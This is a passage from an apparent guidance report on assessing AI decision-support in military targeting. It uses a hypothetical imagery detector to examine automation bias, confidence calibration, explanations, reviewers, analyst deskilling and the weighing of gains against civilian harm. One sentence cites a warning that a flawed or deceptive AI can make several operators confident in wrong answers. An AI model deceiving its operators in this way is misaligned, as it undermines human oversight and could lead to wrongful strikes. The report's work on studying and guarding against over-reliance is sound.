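The gap does not measure everything that makes a display useful. Both displays put the groups in the same order, so the analyst can use even the poorly calibrated one to decide which flags to open first. A display that showed 18 per cent on every flag would have almost no calibration error, but it would not help her tell one flag from another.

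She should use the percentage shown with each flag to decide how much more evidence to look for, and should look for more if a false report could lead to a strike. She should not simply accept 60 of every 100 flags shown at 60 per cent.

To check calibration, the team needs a fair number of flags whose true content it knows. If 15 of 50 flags prove correct, the true share could plausibly be from 19 to 44 per cent. The result also applies only to conditions like those of the test, so a display that is accurate over desert may be badly wrong over snow.

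### Showing confidence

A confidence figure takes seconds to read and can direct an analyst's attention to doubtful cases, but the raw figures often need correcting first. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how inaccurate confidence scores affect users. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60, 70 or 80 per cent depending on the group. People who saw inflated scores followed wrong advice 41 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those who saw accurate scores.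 Only 26 per cent of the group shown inflated scores recognised that the AI was overconfident. People who saw scores that were too low adopted less of the AI's advice, and their accuracy improved less.

Even accurate confidence figures involve a trade-off. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence over-relied on its advice less often but under-relied on it more often. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each one-point rise in a person's initial confidence cut the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42 per cent. An analyst who is wrongly sure of her own judgement may therefore ignore a good display.

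*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people did better when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This could happen when people would otherwise ignore an AI that is better than they are. If most of a tool's flags are false, however, overstating its confidence would probably lead to more false reports.

### Explanations and underlying evidence

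Experiments suggest that explanations, which are meant to let users check a system's reasoning, often just make them more willing to agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. People accepted right advice more often with explanations (74.6 per cent of the time) than without them (69.9 per cent). They rejected wrong advice about as often (37.7 per cent with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance). Their decisions improved overall, but mainly because accepting more advice helps when three-quarters of it is right. The same habit could do harm with the imagery tool, because most of its flags are wrong.

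Explanations are most likely to increase acceptance of wrong advice when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task unaided, because the user then has little to judge them by except how plausible they sound. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking was easier than solving the problem unaided. For example, if the explanation is that a vehicle has four axles and a long tube on its back, an analyst can look for both in seconds. If the explanation is that the vehicle's movements are typical of a missile unit, she might need hours to check.

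Explanations can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, yet they felt surer. When given more detailed information, the Israeli personnel described earlier became as willing to approve strikes based on an AI's information as on a human officer's, but this does not show that their decisions were more accurate. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual output in terms people understand, and puts more weight on testing how the system performs.

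Users who can see the evidence behind an AI's advice can judge that evidence for themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents for each claim without leaving the screen. They used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

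Explanations reduced checking. Without one, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the groups used wrong verdicts, so reading less evidence did not clearly lead to worse decisions. A cautious designer could still show the analyst the raw image first and make her open the explanation separately.

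Evidence can mislead too. Some participants gave more credit to documents containing statistics, although they did not know who had produced them. Each piece of evidence shown to a military user should carry its source and date. The officials who targeted the school in Minab reportedly used satellite images about seven years old.

### Asking for a judgement first

An analyst who has to record her own answer before seeing the system's must give the case at least some thought. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. According to *AI Watchdog*, they have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have.

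Forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures failed particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. This failure deserves attention because judging how dangerous a person is from incomplete records resembles some targeting work more closely than most laboratory tasks do.

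*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective of these measures frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can add mental load and worsen performance. At the end of a long shift, an analyst may type any answer just to reveal the label.

In the imagery tool, the analyst already knows part of the software's advice, because she knows it flagged the tile. Her first answer would be more independent if the unit mixed in some tiles the software had not flagged, without telling her which they were. Kahn and colleagues had the West Point cadets answer before they saw any advice, so the cadets' low rate of overreliance may not apply to a system that shows its answer immediately.

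### Independent sources and second reviewers

JSP 936 recommends identifying alternative sources where AI advises an operator (paragraph 42). It adds that the team should include the AI's influence, and its consequences, in the overall risk analysis (paragraph 43).

For a flagged vehicle, an alternative source might be a patrol's report or a radar image that the detector has not processed.

Agreement between parts of one system is a poor substitute. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's overall advice along with two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People still treated agreement as confirmation, while disagreement did not change their decisions. Participants who saw the separate assessments rejected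 wrong advice less often than those who did not (35.8 against 41.9 per cent) and accepted right advice more often (74.7 against 69.8 per cent). If the same shifts occurred with the imagery tool, analysts would report about two more vehicles and 12 more false alarms a day.

Requiring an outside source can also cause misses. A real launcher that only the satellite has seen would go unreported, at least until another source became available.

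A second reviewer may catch mistakes that the first made through haste or fatigue, but adds little if both err on the same images. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) warns that a flawed or deceptive AI can cause such shared errors and make several operators confident in wrong answers. Having the second reviewer judge the raw tile without the tool's label or her colleague's answer would help more than asking her how sure she is, which would not solve this problem.

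Two reviewers can also reject too many correct flags. If each accepts 95 per cent of correct flags and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree would let through about 41 of the 45 flagged vehicles. That is only one more than analysts found without the tool, although there would be far fewer false alarms. The second reviewer could be another AI, but Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a disagreeing second opinion reduced reliance on the first AI whether or not that AI was right.

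### Slowing high-consequence decisions

A compulsory pause before a strike gives staff time to look for contrary evidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may default to a model's output when a task demands more time and attention than they have. A pause could reduce that pressure.

There is little direct evidence that pauses help, and waiting does not guarantee scrutiny. Everyone in the car experiment had to look at each advertisement for at least 20 seconds, yet participants accepted between 56 and 65 per cent of the wrong advice, depending on the group. No group went without the delay, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. In a headquarters, staff may let the time pass without checking anything, or describe an urgent strike as routine to avoid the pause. A mobile target may also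 leave during the pause. A pause is more useful if staff have a specific task to do during it, such as comparing a current image with an older one.

### What the remedies cost

All seven remedies use up some of the time the tool saves. The next table gives invented figures for how much time they take when the imagery tool is used with careful review. That review produces 63 reports a day from the 244 flags, and ten of those reports could lead to a strike.

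| Remedy | Extra work | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | 5 seconds for each flag | 0.3 |
| Explanation | 20 seconds for each flag | 1.4 |
| Underlying evidence | 30 seconds for each flag | 2.0 |
| Own judgement first | 15 seconds for each flag | 1.0 |
| Independent source | 5 minutes for each report | 5.3 |
| Second reviewer | 60 seconds for each report | 1.1 |
| Pause with further checks | 15 minutes for each report that could lead to a strike | 2.5 |
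| **Total** | | **13.5** |

With all seven in place, the daily work rises from 4.1 hours to 17.6. The tool still saves about 24 of the original 41.7 hours, but the unit needs three analysts instead of one. A unit that started with only 20 hours of analyst time would save little more than two hours.

Few units would need everything in the table. The explanation takes more time than a second reviewer and has weaker evidence behind it, so it is an obvious candidate to drop. The team could also search for an independent source only for the ten reports that could lead to a strike, which would cut the time that search takes from 5.3 hours to less than one. Whatever the team chooses, it should subtract the added time before claiming a workload gain.

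### Dividing the work between analyst and machine

A team needs to know which task each check protects before adding it. Paragraph 124 of JSP 936 calls the allocation of functions between human and machine critical to systems in which the two work together. Paragraph 125 requires the team to analyse this allocation for every mode and level of autonomy. The analysis must ensure that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them, with no "accountability gap". It must also identify how people contribute to safety, performance and resilience, and how the design supports those contributions.

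For the imagery tool, the analysis might begin like this.

| Function | Who does it | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first look at every tile | Tool | Who is accountable for vehicles it does not flag? |
| Set the threshold for a flag | Supplier, then the unit | Who may change it, and on what evidence? |
| Judge each flagged vehicle | Analyst | Does she have enough time in the busiest hour? |
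| Check whether older records are still true | Nobody yet | Who will do this, and before which decisions? |

The last row shows the kind of gap officials described after the Minab strike. Writing "human review" beside every function would hide such a gap. The team should name a person or post for each function and check that the person responsible has the information and authority to act.

### Training people to notice failure

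JSP 936 treats training as how users learn to calibrate their trust under different conditions. Paragraph 129 includes those who decide whether to use the system, so commanders need training as well as analysts. The same paragraph calls it "essential" that training cover edge cases that put the team under stress and trigger "reversionary ways of working", meaning a return to manual or other fallback methods. Paragraph 130 says the analysis of training needs should consider how users will learn the system's behaviour and limits.

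An exercise for the imagery tool could introduce snow or new camouflage without warning. Analysts would have to notice that the tool's flags had become unreliable, tell the commander, and start searching raw tiles. One analyst with six hours of viewing time could search only 1,440 of the 10,000 tiles, so the exercise would also test whether the unit knows which tiles to search first and whom to call in. Regular practice may also help analysts keep their skill at searching without the tool.

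Warnings alone are unlikely to produce good calibration. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. This time 74 per cent of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected good advice more often, so their results did not improve significantly. Training should therefore include cases where the system is right and the analyst is wrong.

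In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence and had to predict whether it was right, so they had to learn whether it was overconfident or underconfident. The median session took about nine minutes. A unit could run a similar drill using past flags from its own tool, if it knew which of them had been correct.

Analysts also need to know what a tool was built for. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that they need not learn to build or operate AI, but should be able to ask whether the tool addresses the decision-maker's question, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents. He warns that people examine results less carefully when they match expectations. His essay has not been peer-reviewed and does not test a course. Some evidence suggests that brief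 training can improve the narrower skill of recognising AI-generated images, as it did for the 32 analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, but this skill is different from knowing when to overrule a detector.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

Critics say promising to keep a "human in the loop" can become an excuse for a weak system. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) describes human oversight as necessary for now but insufficient. People cannot always respond quickly enough or detect every unusual failure, and an AI-written explanation may hide the flaw they are looking for. LASR wants systems that are robust in themselves, with human oversight as one of a wider set of checks.

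The imagery tool is an example of this, because someone who reviews only its flags won't find the five vehicles it misses. The MOD rates residual risk, so a team could also improve its rating on paper by adding a reviewer instead of fixing the detector.

Dstl researchers Boardman and McNeish reply in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that human involvement should mean much more than a final click. They acknowledge the danger of "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy. That person may take the blame for a failure she had no real power to prevent. But people also exercise control when they choose training data, set requirements, test the system, limit where it may operate and review what it did. Some of these choices can prevent errors that no operator could catch in time.

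Boardman and McNeish list six things that determine how much control a user has: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. They also draft requirements with blanks for measurable values, such as how much time counts as "sufficient". For the imagery tool, an assessor could set that value at 60 seconds per flag in the busiest hour, then test whether the unit achieves it.

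The reply is convincing about where control can come from, but when responsibility extends from a supplier's engineers to a commander, each may assume that someone else has dealt with a problem. Boardman and McNeish accept that practical methods need significant further work, and that people may lose control when several systems interact. A team could also use careful design as a reason to shorten the final review. JSP 936 offers some protection by requiring the team to re-examine how people exert control whenever the context of use changes. For a strike, though, earlier involvement cannot replace a real decision at the end, because the people who chose the training images and set the threshold could not have known that this particular lorry was carrying flour.

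## Assessing the loss of analyst skill and judgement

An exercise in which the imagery tool fails may show that analysts search raw tiles badly, but not whether they ever did it well. Deskilling can mean that an experienced analyst's skill fades from disuse, or that a new analyst who has only reviewed flags never acquires it. A commander can also lose practice in deciding what is right when the rules leave room for judgement, a loss the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling".

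These losses need different remedies. A refresher course may restore a faded skill, but someone who never learned to search needs full training, and the colleagues who could have provided it may have left. Neither kind of training will help a commander who has stopped asking whether a strike is justified.

### What reviewing flags does not teach

In the hypothetical imagery unit, seven analysts without the tool share 10,000 tiles a day. Each reviews about 1,430 tiles, of which about seven show a vehicle of interest. With the tool, a single analyst reviews 244 flagged tiles, 45 of which show one. She gets about six times as much practice at judging whether an object is the right kind of vehicle, so she may well get better at it.

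The analyst gets no practice at searching, which means deciding where to look and noticing things nobody has pointed out. She never sees the five vehicles a day that the detector misses. After a year she will know a great deal about the vehicles it can find but very little about those she would have to find herself if it failed.

Flags also give analysts less practice at comparing possible explanations. An unaided analyst who notices an odd shape has to think of what it could be, such as a launcher, a crane or a grain lorry, and look for evidence that separates them. A reviewer starts with the software's answer and only has to accept or reject it. *Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026) raises a similar worry about crime analysis, where AI may fill gaps between clues with assumptions and offer a complete account while investigators' own ideas are still vague. The short position paper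 has no data on this, but it cites research suggesting that people who receive a colleague's insight too early may focus on it without checking its quality.

Analysts also need to know when their own evidence is too weak. They learn this by committing to an answer and later finding out it was wrong. A reviewer who accepts an incorrect flag from the software can blame the software, and if nobody tells her the flag was wrong, she learns nothing from the mistake.

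Research on learning gives some reason to expect these effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes how recalling information, monitoring one's own work and correcting errors make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. Psychologists call these desirable difficulties. People may therefore learn less when software does this work for them.

### Experienced doctors who work with AI

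The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that may become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen, much as the imagery tool marks vehicles.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI. In the later period, the clinics used AI on some days but not others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

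| | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 28.4 per cent | 22.4 per cent | 25.3 per cent |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

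The last column gives some reason for doubt. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Lost skill could explain this if the AI compensated for only part of the loss, but so could anything that affected both kinds of day. The clinics performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, nearly twice as many as before, mainly because the suspension of a national screening programme freed capacity. Busier doctors may look less carefully without having lost any skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could significantly affect how many adenomas they find. She also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after adjustment.

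The same figures show why a unit should measure its baseline before introducing the software. A clinic that compared days with and without AI only after its introduction would have concluded that AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some published trials have overestimated the benefit of AI in this way.

A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

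| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often and two about as often, but some performed too few examinations in the last period for their individual results to mean much.

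Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. An intelligence unit in an outage would be more like the Polish clinics, because its analysts would have relied on the tool the day before.

A third team, led by Okumura, followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling, though it notes that the team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors might have improved over three years anyway. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which cannot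 be right, because the Polish study included only experienced doctors.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls this evidence inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence suggests that routine use of AI may weaken unaided performance within months, but nobody has yet shown that it does so reliably or permanently.

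### People who learn with AI help

Experiments on learning are more relevant to new analysts. Fan reviews several, and their results depend heavily on what the AI does for the learner. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 school mathematics students, a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores by 17 per cent on a later exam taken without AI. When the same model gave hints instead of solutions, practice scores rose by 127 per cent and the researchers detected no loss on the exam.

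Shen and Tamkin tested a group closer to working analysts, professional software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster at the task. Engineers who handed the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who engaged with its answers. However, the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who engaged may already have been better learners.

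*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. This gap may not reflect a loss of skill, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the initial gain may not have been learning. Fan, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the gains were concentrated among students who used the AI to explain concepts. Those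 who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it.

A supervisor can't tell from assisted work whether a learner uses AI to supplement practice or to replace it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI while differing in the skill they have acquired. Supervised contests that ban AI seem to admit learners who use it as a supplement and exclude those who use it as a substitute.

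A detector that marks vehicles is more like the tutor that gave solutions than the one that gave hints, so new analysts who start with marked images may learn less about searching than their output suggests. However, these experiments mostly covered short periods of study, and a military career leaves more time to catch up.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. The accidents have become the standard military example of the risks of relying on people to supervise machines. Freedburg (2017), writing in Breaking Defense, places them among cases in which people could not switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it.

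John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, later examined the case. CNAS, the Washington think tank that published his *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), summarised the causes as a "complex mix of human and machine failures" (CNAS, 2017). This fits Horowitz and Kahn's account, described earlier.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy equipment and develop software. It applies this explanation to Patriot and to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, in which ten sailors died. The US Navy first blamed the ship's crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. In its own review, the navy said that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators who are proficient with older equipment. Such a crew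 may still have its skills, but they may no longer suit the equipment.

The Patriot accidents cannot show that automation eroded the crews' abilities, because the crews might have lost the skill to question an identification, never learned it, or had it but lacked the time or information to use it. Practice would help in the first case and fuller training in the second, but a crew without time or information needs a different system. Assessors can still learn from Patriot that the handover from machine to person needs to be rehearsed. Intelligence analysts usually have longer to take over than air-defence crews, but their mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

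### Practice in moral judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the idea of moral deskilling to commanders. They start from Aristotle's concept of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well. People acquire it by deliberating and acting, so an officer who repeatedly accepts recommendations without reflection makes a habit of it.

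On this argument, the danger remains even if the software improves. An accurate recommendation may lead to a better strike decision while giving the commander less reason to think it through. The temptation to skip that thinking is greatest when time is short and the answer looks technically correct. Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose these systems, and they warn that an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence.

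Their case is philosophical and offers no measurements. It also depends on how much moral judgement officers exercised before they had the software. A commander who used to sign whatever the staff put forward had little practice to lose. Software could give commanders more practice if it saved time on routine work and they spent that time on difficult cases. But if it sends them many more targets to decide on, they may think less about each one.

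A team can test parts of moral judgement even though it has no agreed set of correct answers. For example, the team could give commanders written strike proposals in which one important fact is missing or easy to overlook, such as a clinic that shares the target's electricity supply. Legal and ethical advisers would record who noticed the problem, who asked for more information and what reasons each commander gave, without knowing which commanders regularly used AI. The team should also run this test before launch, because the earlier results from Australian trainee officers suggest that unaided judgement may already be poor.

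### How far this evidence applies to intelligence analysts

None of these studies measured deskilling in intelligence analysts, so the argument that it affects them rests on analogy. Armed forces may hold unpublished results.

Colonoscopy is the closest match for imagery work because both involve visual search with marks on a screen. But doctors find an adenoma in roughly a quarter of examinations, while vehicles appear in one tile in 200. Doctors can also learn from laboratory tests whether the tissue they removed was an adenoma, whereas an analyst may never learn whether a reported vehicle was real, which would make a decline in her skill harder for her to notice. The colonoscopy evidence is less relevant to analysts who weigh written reports or intercepted calls, whose work is closer to the tasks in the learning and programming studies.

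AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the subject. Their search would have missed work in medical or education journals, where most of the studies above belong.

Fan leaves open whether AI has eroded skills across society, arguing that records of AI use cannot settle the question because they show what people produce with AI, not what they can do alone. A unit's production figures have the same limitation.

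### Skills that may be worth losing

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people would want analysts to practise dismissing tiles of cloud and open water when they could spend that time on something more useful. Fan notes that education adapted to earlier technologies by moving on to harder work that machines could not do.

People now also hand over much of the harder work to AI. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant, in which the tasks students delegated most were creating (39.8 per cent) and analysing (30.2 per cent). A team therefore can't assume that analysts will use the time they save on searching to think.

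The unit also has to keep the time the imagery tool saves. Each day, that time would be enough for about 75 half-hour checks of whether a target record is still accurate, but it won't be available if managers use the savings to cut posts.

A team that wants to let a skill go should name the skill that will replace it and measure both. The loss would be justified if analysts demonstrably spent the freed time on the new work and improved at it more than analysts in a similar unit without the tool. They would also have to remain as good at rejecting false flags as before and be able to cope when the tool was unavailable. If the lost skill is searching, analysts may find it hard to cope without the tool. They may also become worse at rejecting false flags if, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, this depends on skill at the unaided task.

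### Listing and measuring the skills

In paragraphs 126 to 128 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence expects AI to change people's tasks and roles by "augmenting rather than replacing them". It recommends that teams consider the effects on the workforce from the outset and re-evaluate them as understanding improves. Teams should also identify and plan for changes in staff numbers, organisation, safety, and the knowledge, skills and experience that people need.

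The expectation that AI will augment people may be optimistic. The UK Ministry of Defence's leaders said in a June 2026 letter to staff that AI would dramatically affect the size and shape of the workforce. A team could also follow paragraph 128 by listing new skills, such as reading confidence scores, but leave out the old skills that analysts will no longer practise.

For the imagery tool, the list might start like this.

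| Skill | Why the unit still needs it | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vehicle in an unmarked tile | To notice what the tool misses and to work without it | Vehicles found and false reports made in tiles with known content |
| Tell the vehicle from similar ones | To reject false flags | Unlabelled images of military and civilian vehicles |
| Compare an image with older records | To notice that a site has changed | Cases in which the existing record is wrong |
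| Recognise weak evidence | To avoid firm reports of doubtful vehicles | Whether stated confidence matches results |
| Decide which tiles to search first | To use limited time well in an outage | A timed exercise with too many tiles to finish |
| Weigh civilian harm against military need | To approve or refuse a strike | Written cases for commanders, scored by independent advisers |

The baseline test needs to be fairly large. Suppose analysts find 80 per cent of vehicles unaided. To have a good chance of detecting a later fall to 70 per cent, the team needs about 300 vehicles in each test. At the normal rate of one vehicle in 200 tiles, that would take 60,000 tiles and 250 hours. Using test sets with a vehicle in one tile in 20 would cut this to 6,000 tiles and 25 hours, or about three and a half hours for each of seven analysts. Searching is easier when vehicles are common, so the score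 would not predict performance on an ordinary day. It could still reveal a change if every test used the same mix of tiles with and without vehicles.

A test of this size measures the unit better than it measures any one analyst. Each analyst would see only about 43 vehicles, so her score could shift by about 17 percentage points between tests by chance. The team shouldn't judge her on one result, but it should look for analysts whose scores keep falling while the unit's average stays level.

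Whether tests are supervised also matters. Fan describes an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. An "unaided" test of analysts may be equally misleading if they can consult the tool while taking it.

### Unaided work and entry-level tasks

Regular unaided work takes little time compared with what the tool saves. If a unit keeps three analysts and each searches raw tiles for two hours a week, they will spend six hours a week in total and cover 1,440 tiles containing about seven vehicles of interest. The tool saves more than 37 hours a day. The unit should include some older tiles whose content it already knows, so that analysts can learn their results soon afterwards.

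Nobody knows whether two hours is enough. The Polish doctors still performed 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the later period. If their decline was a real loss of skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it. A unit should therefore treat the schedule as provisional and increase the hours if scores fall.

New analysts need more protection because they learn to search by working through empty tiles, which is also the dullest work in the unit. Fan cites economists who warn that automating entry-level tasks can remove the way junior staff learn skills that are hard to teach formally. A unit could have newcomers search raw tiles for their first month. At six hours a day for 20 days, each would see 28,800 tiles but only about 144 vehicles, so the unit might add more examples of vehicles from its archive.

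The tool can help with this training if the analyst answers before seeing its output. She would mark what she sees, then compare her marks with the tool's and with the known content of the tile. Fan cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues, with 968 people, that gives some support for this order. Participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided their attempts, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. Empathic communication is very different from vehicle recognition, so the unit should check that the method works for its own recruits. The unit could move recruits on to reviewing flags once they can find vehicles unaided about as well as the original analysts did.

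### Retesting

The team should retest the same people after about three months, since the Polish study reported a decline within that time, and again after a year. Otherwise, if weaker analysts leave, the unit's average could rise even though everyone who stayed has got worse.

Each retest needs new images, which may be harder or easier than the old ones. The team can prepare two sets of images, give each set to half the analysts in the first test, and swap the sets at the retest. It should also test a similar unit that does not yet have the tool. For example, if unaided detection falls from 80 to 70 per cent in the unit with the tool and from 80 to 77 per cent in the unit without it, only about 7 of the 10 percentage points could be due to the tool.

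Analysts should take the retest on an ordinary working day, without weeks of special practice beforehand. The unit needs to know how well they would search if the tool failed that morning, and a test taken after a refresher course would not show this.

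## Weighing the gains against the harms

A team that has measured workload, errors, reliance and skill still has to decide whether the gains justify the harms, and there is no common unit for comparing them. For the hypothetical imagery tool, the gains are mostly hours saved and vehicles found, while the harms include wrongful strikes and analysts who can no longer search unaided.

### What the outweighing test leaves open

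In paragraph 52 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to make the effects on people "as positive as possible" and to justify the positive effects as outweighing the negative ones. Paragraph 55 applies a similar test to systems meant to have a military effect, but it uses "should" rather than "must" and takes into account the information available in the context of use.

"As positive as possible" is the harder standard to meet. A tool that does more good than harm can still fail it if another way of using the tool would do less harm for nearly the same gain. The team therefore needs to compare several ways of using the tool with each other and with using no tool. The training card *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development* similarly requires that no better alternative exists for a case to be strong. It treats human-centricity as in effect a cost-benefit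 analysis, but a strong case also requires that the system enhances human life and wellbeing and that the motive for introducing it is sound.

It is unclear from paragraph 52 whether every group must benefit or whether the gains need only exceed the harms in total. A targeting tool could never meet the first requirement, because the crews of the vehicles it finds will be worse off. The second would allow analysts' shorter shifts to offset lorry drivers' deaths. A reasonable compromise is to require that no group of civilians be worse off than at the baseline.

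The assessment should also cover the whole time the unit expects to keep the tool, including the days when the tool fails. Lost skill shows up later than saved hours, so an assessment that covers only the first quarter will favour the tool.

The scale of use can also change whether the gains outweigh the harms. With careful review, the tool produces 20 false alarms a day instead of 50. If the unit used the saved time to search ten times the area, the number would rise to about 200. Each report would be as reliable as before, but false alarms would put many more people at risk.

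JSP 936 says that teams will "almost always" have to balance one ethical principle against another, and that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness. The training card *How do we balance or choose between competing Principles?* leaves this balancing to professional discretion. It says that experienced operators usually find solutions that peers, commanders, lawyers and even the enemy would accept, and calls this the "reasonableness test". This advice is sensible for familiar dilemmas but less helpful for a new tool that nobody has much experience with. The card's list of people who should find the solution acceptable also omits civilians.

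### Four ways to decide

The MOD's rating table is based on a risk matrix, which rates risks by impact and likelihood. This method is quick, lets a department compare very different projects, and brings rare but grave harms to the attention of senior people. However, its bands are coarse. If "unlikely" covers everything from 1 to 10 per cent a year, a tool with a 2 per cent chance of causing a strike on a family's lorry gets the same rating as one with a 9 per cent chance. A team can also lower its rating by splitting one serious risk into several smaller ones. Most importantly, the matrix leaves out benefits, so it can help identify who should decide on a project but cannot show what they should decide.

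Cost-benefit totals include benefits and require the team to state how large it thinks each effect is. But converting every effect into a single measure, such as money, causes problems. The imagery tool saves 37.6 hours a day, or about 13,300 hours over 355 working days. At an invented £40 an hour, that is worth about £530,000 a year. If the team valued a life at £2 million, the saving would offset one additional civilian death roughly every four years. Few people would accept that trade, even though the arithmetic is correct. The total also doesn't show that the military unit gets the savings while a civilian dies.

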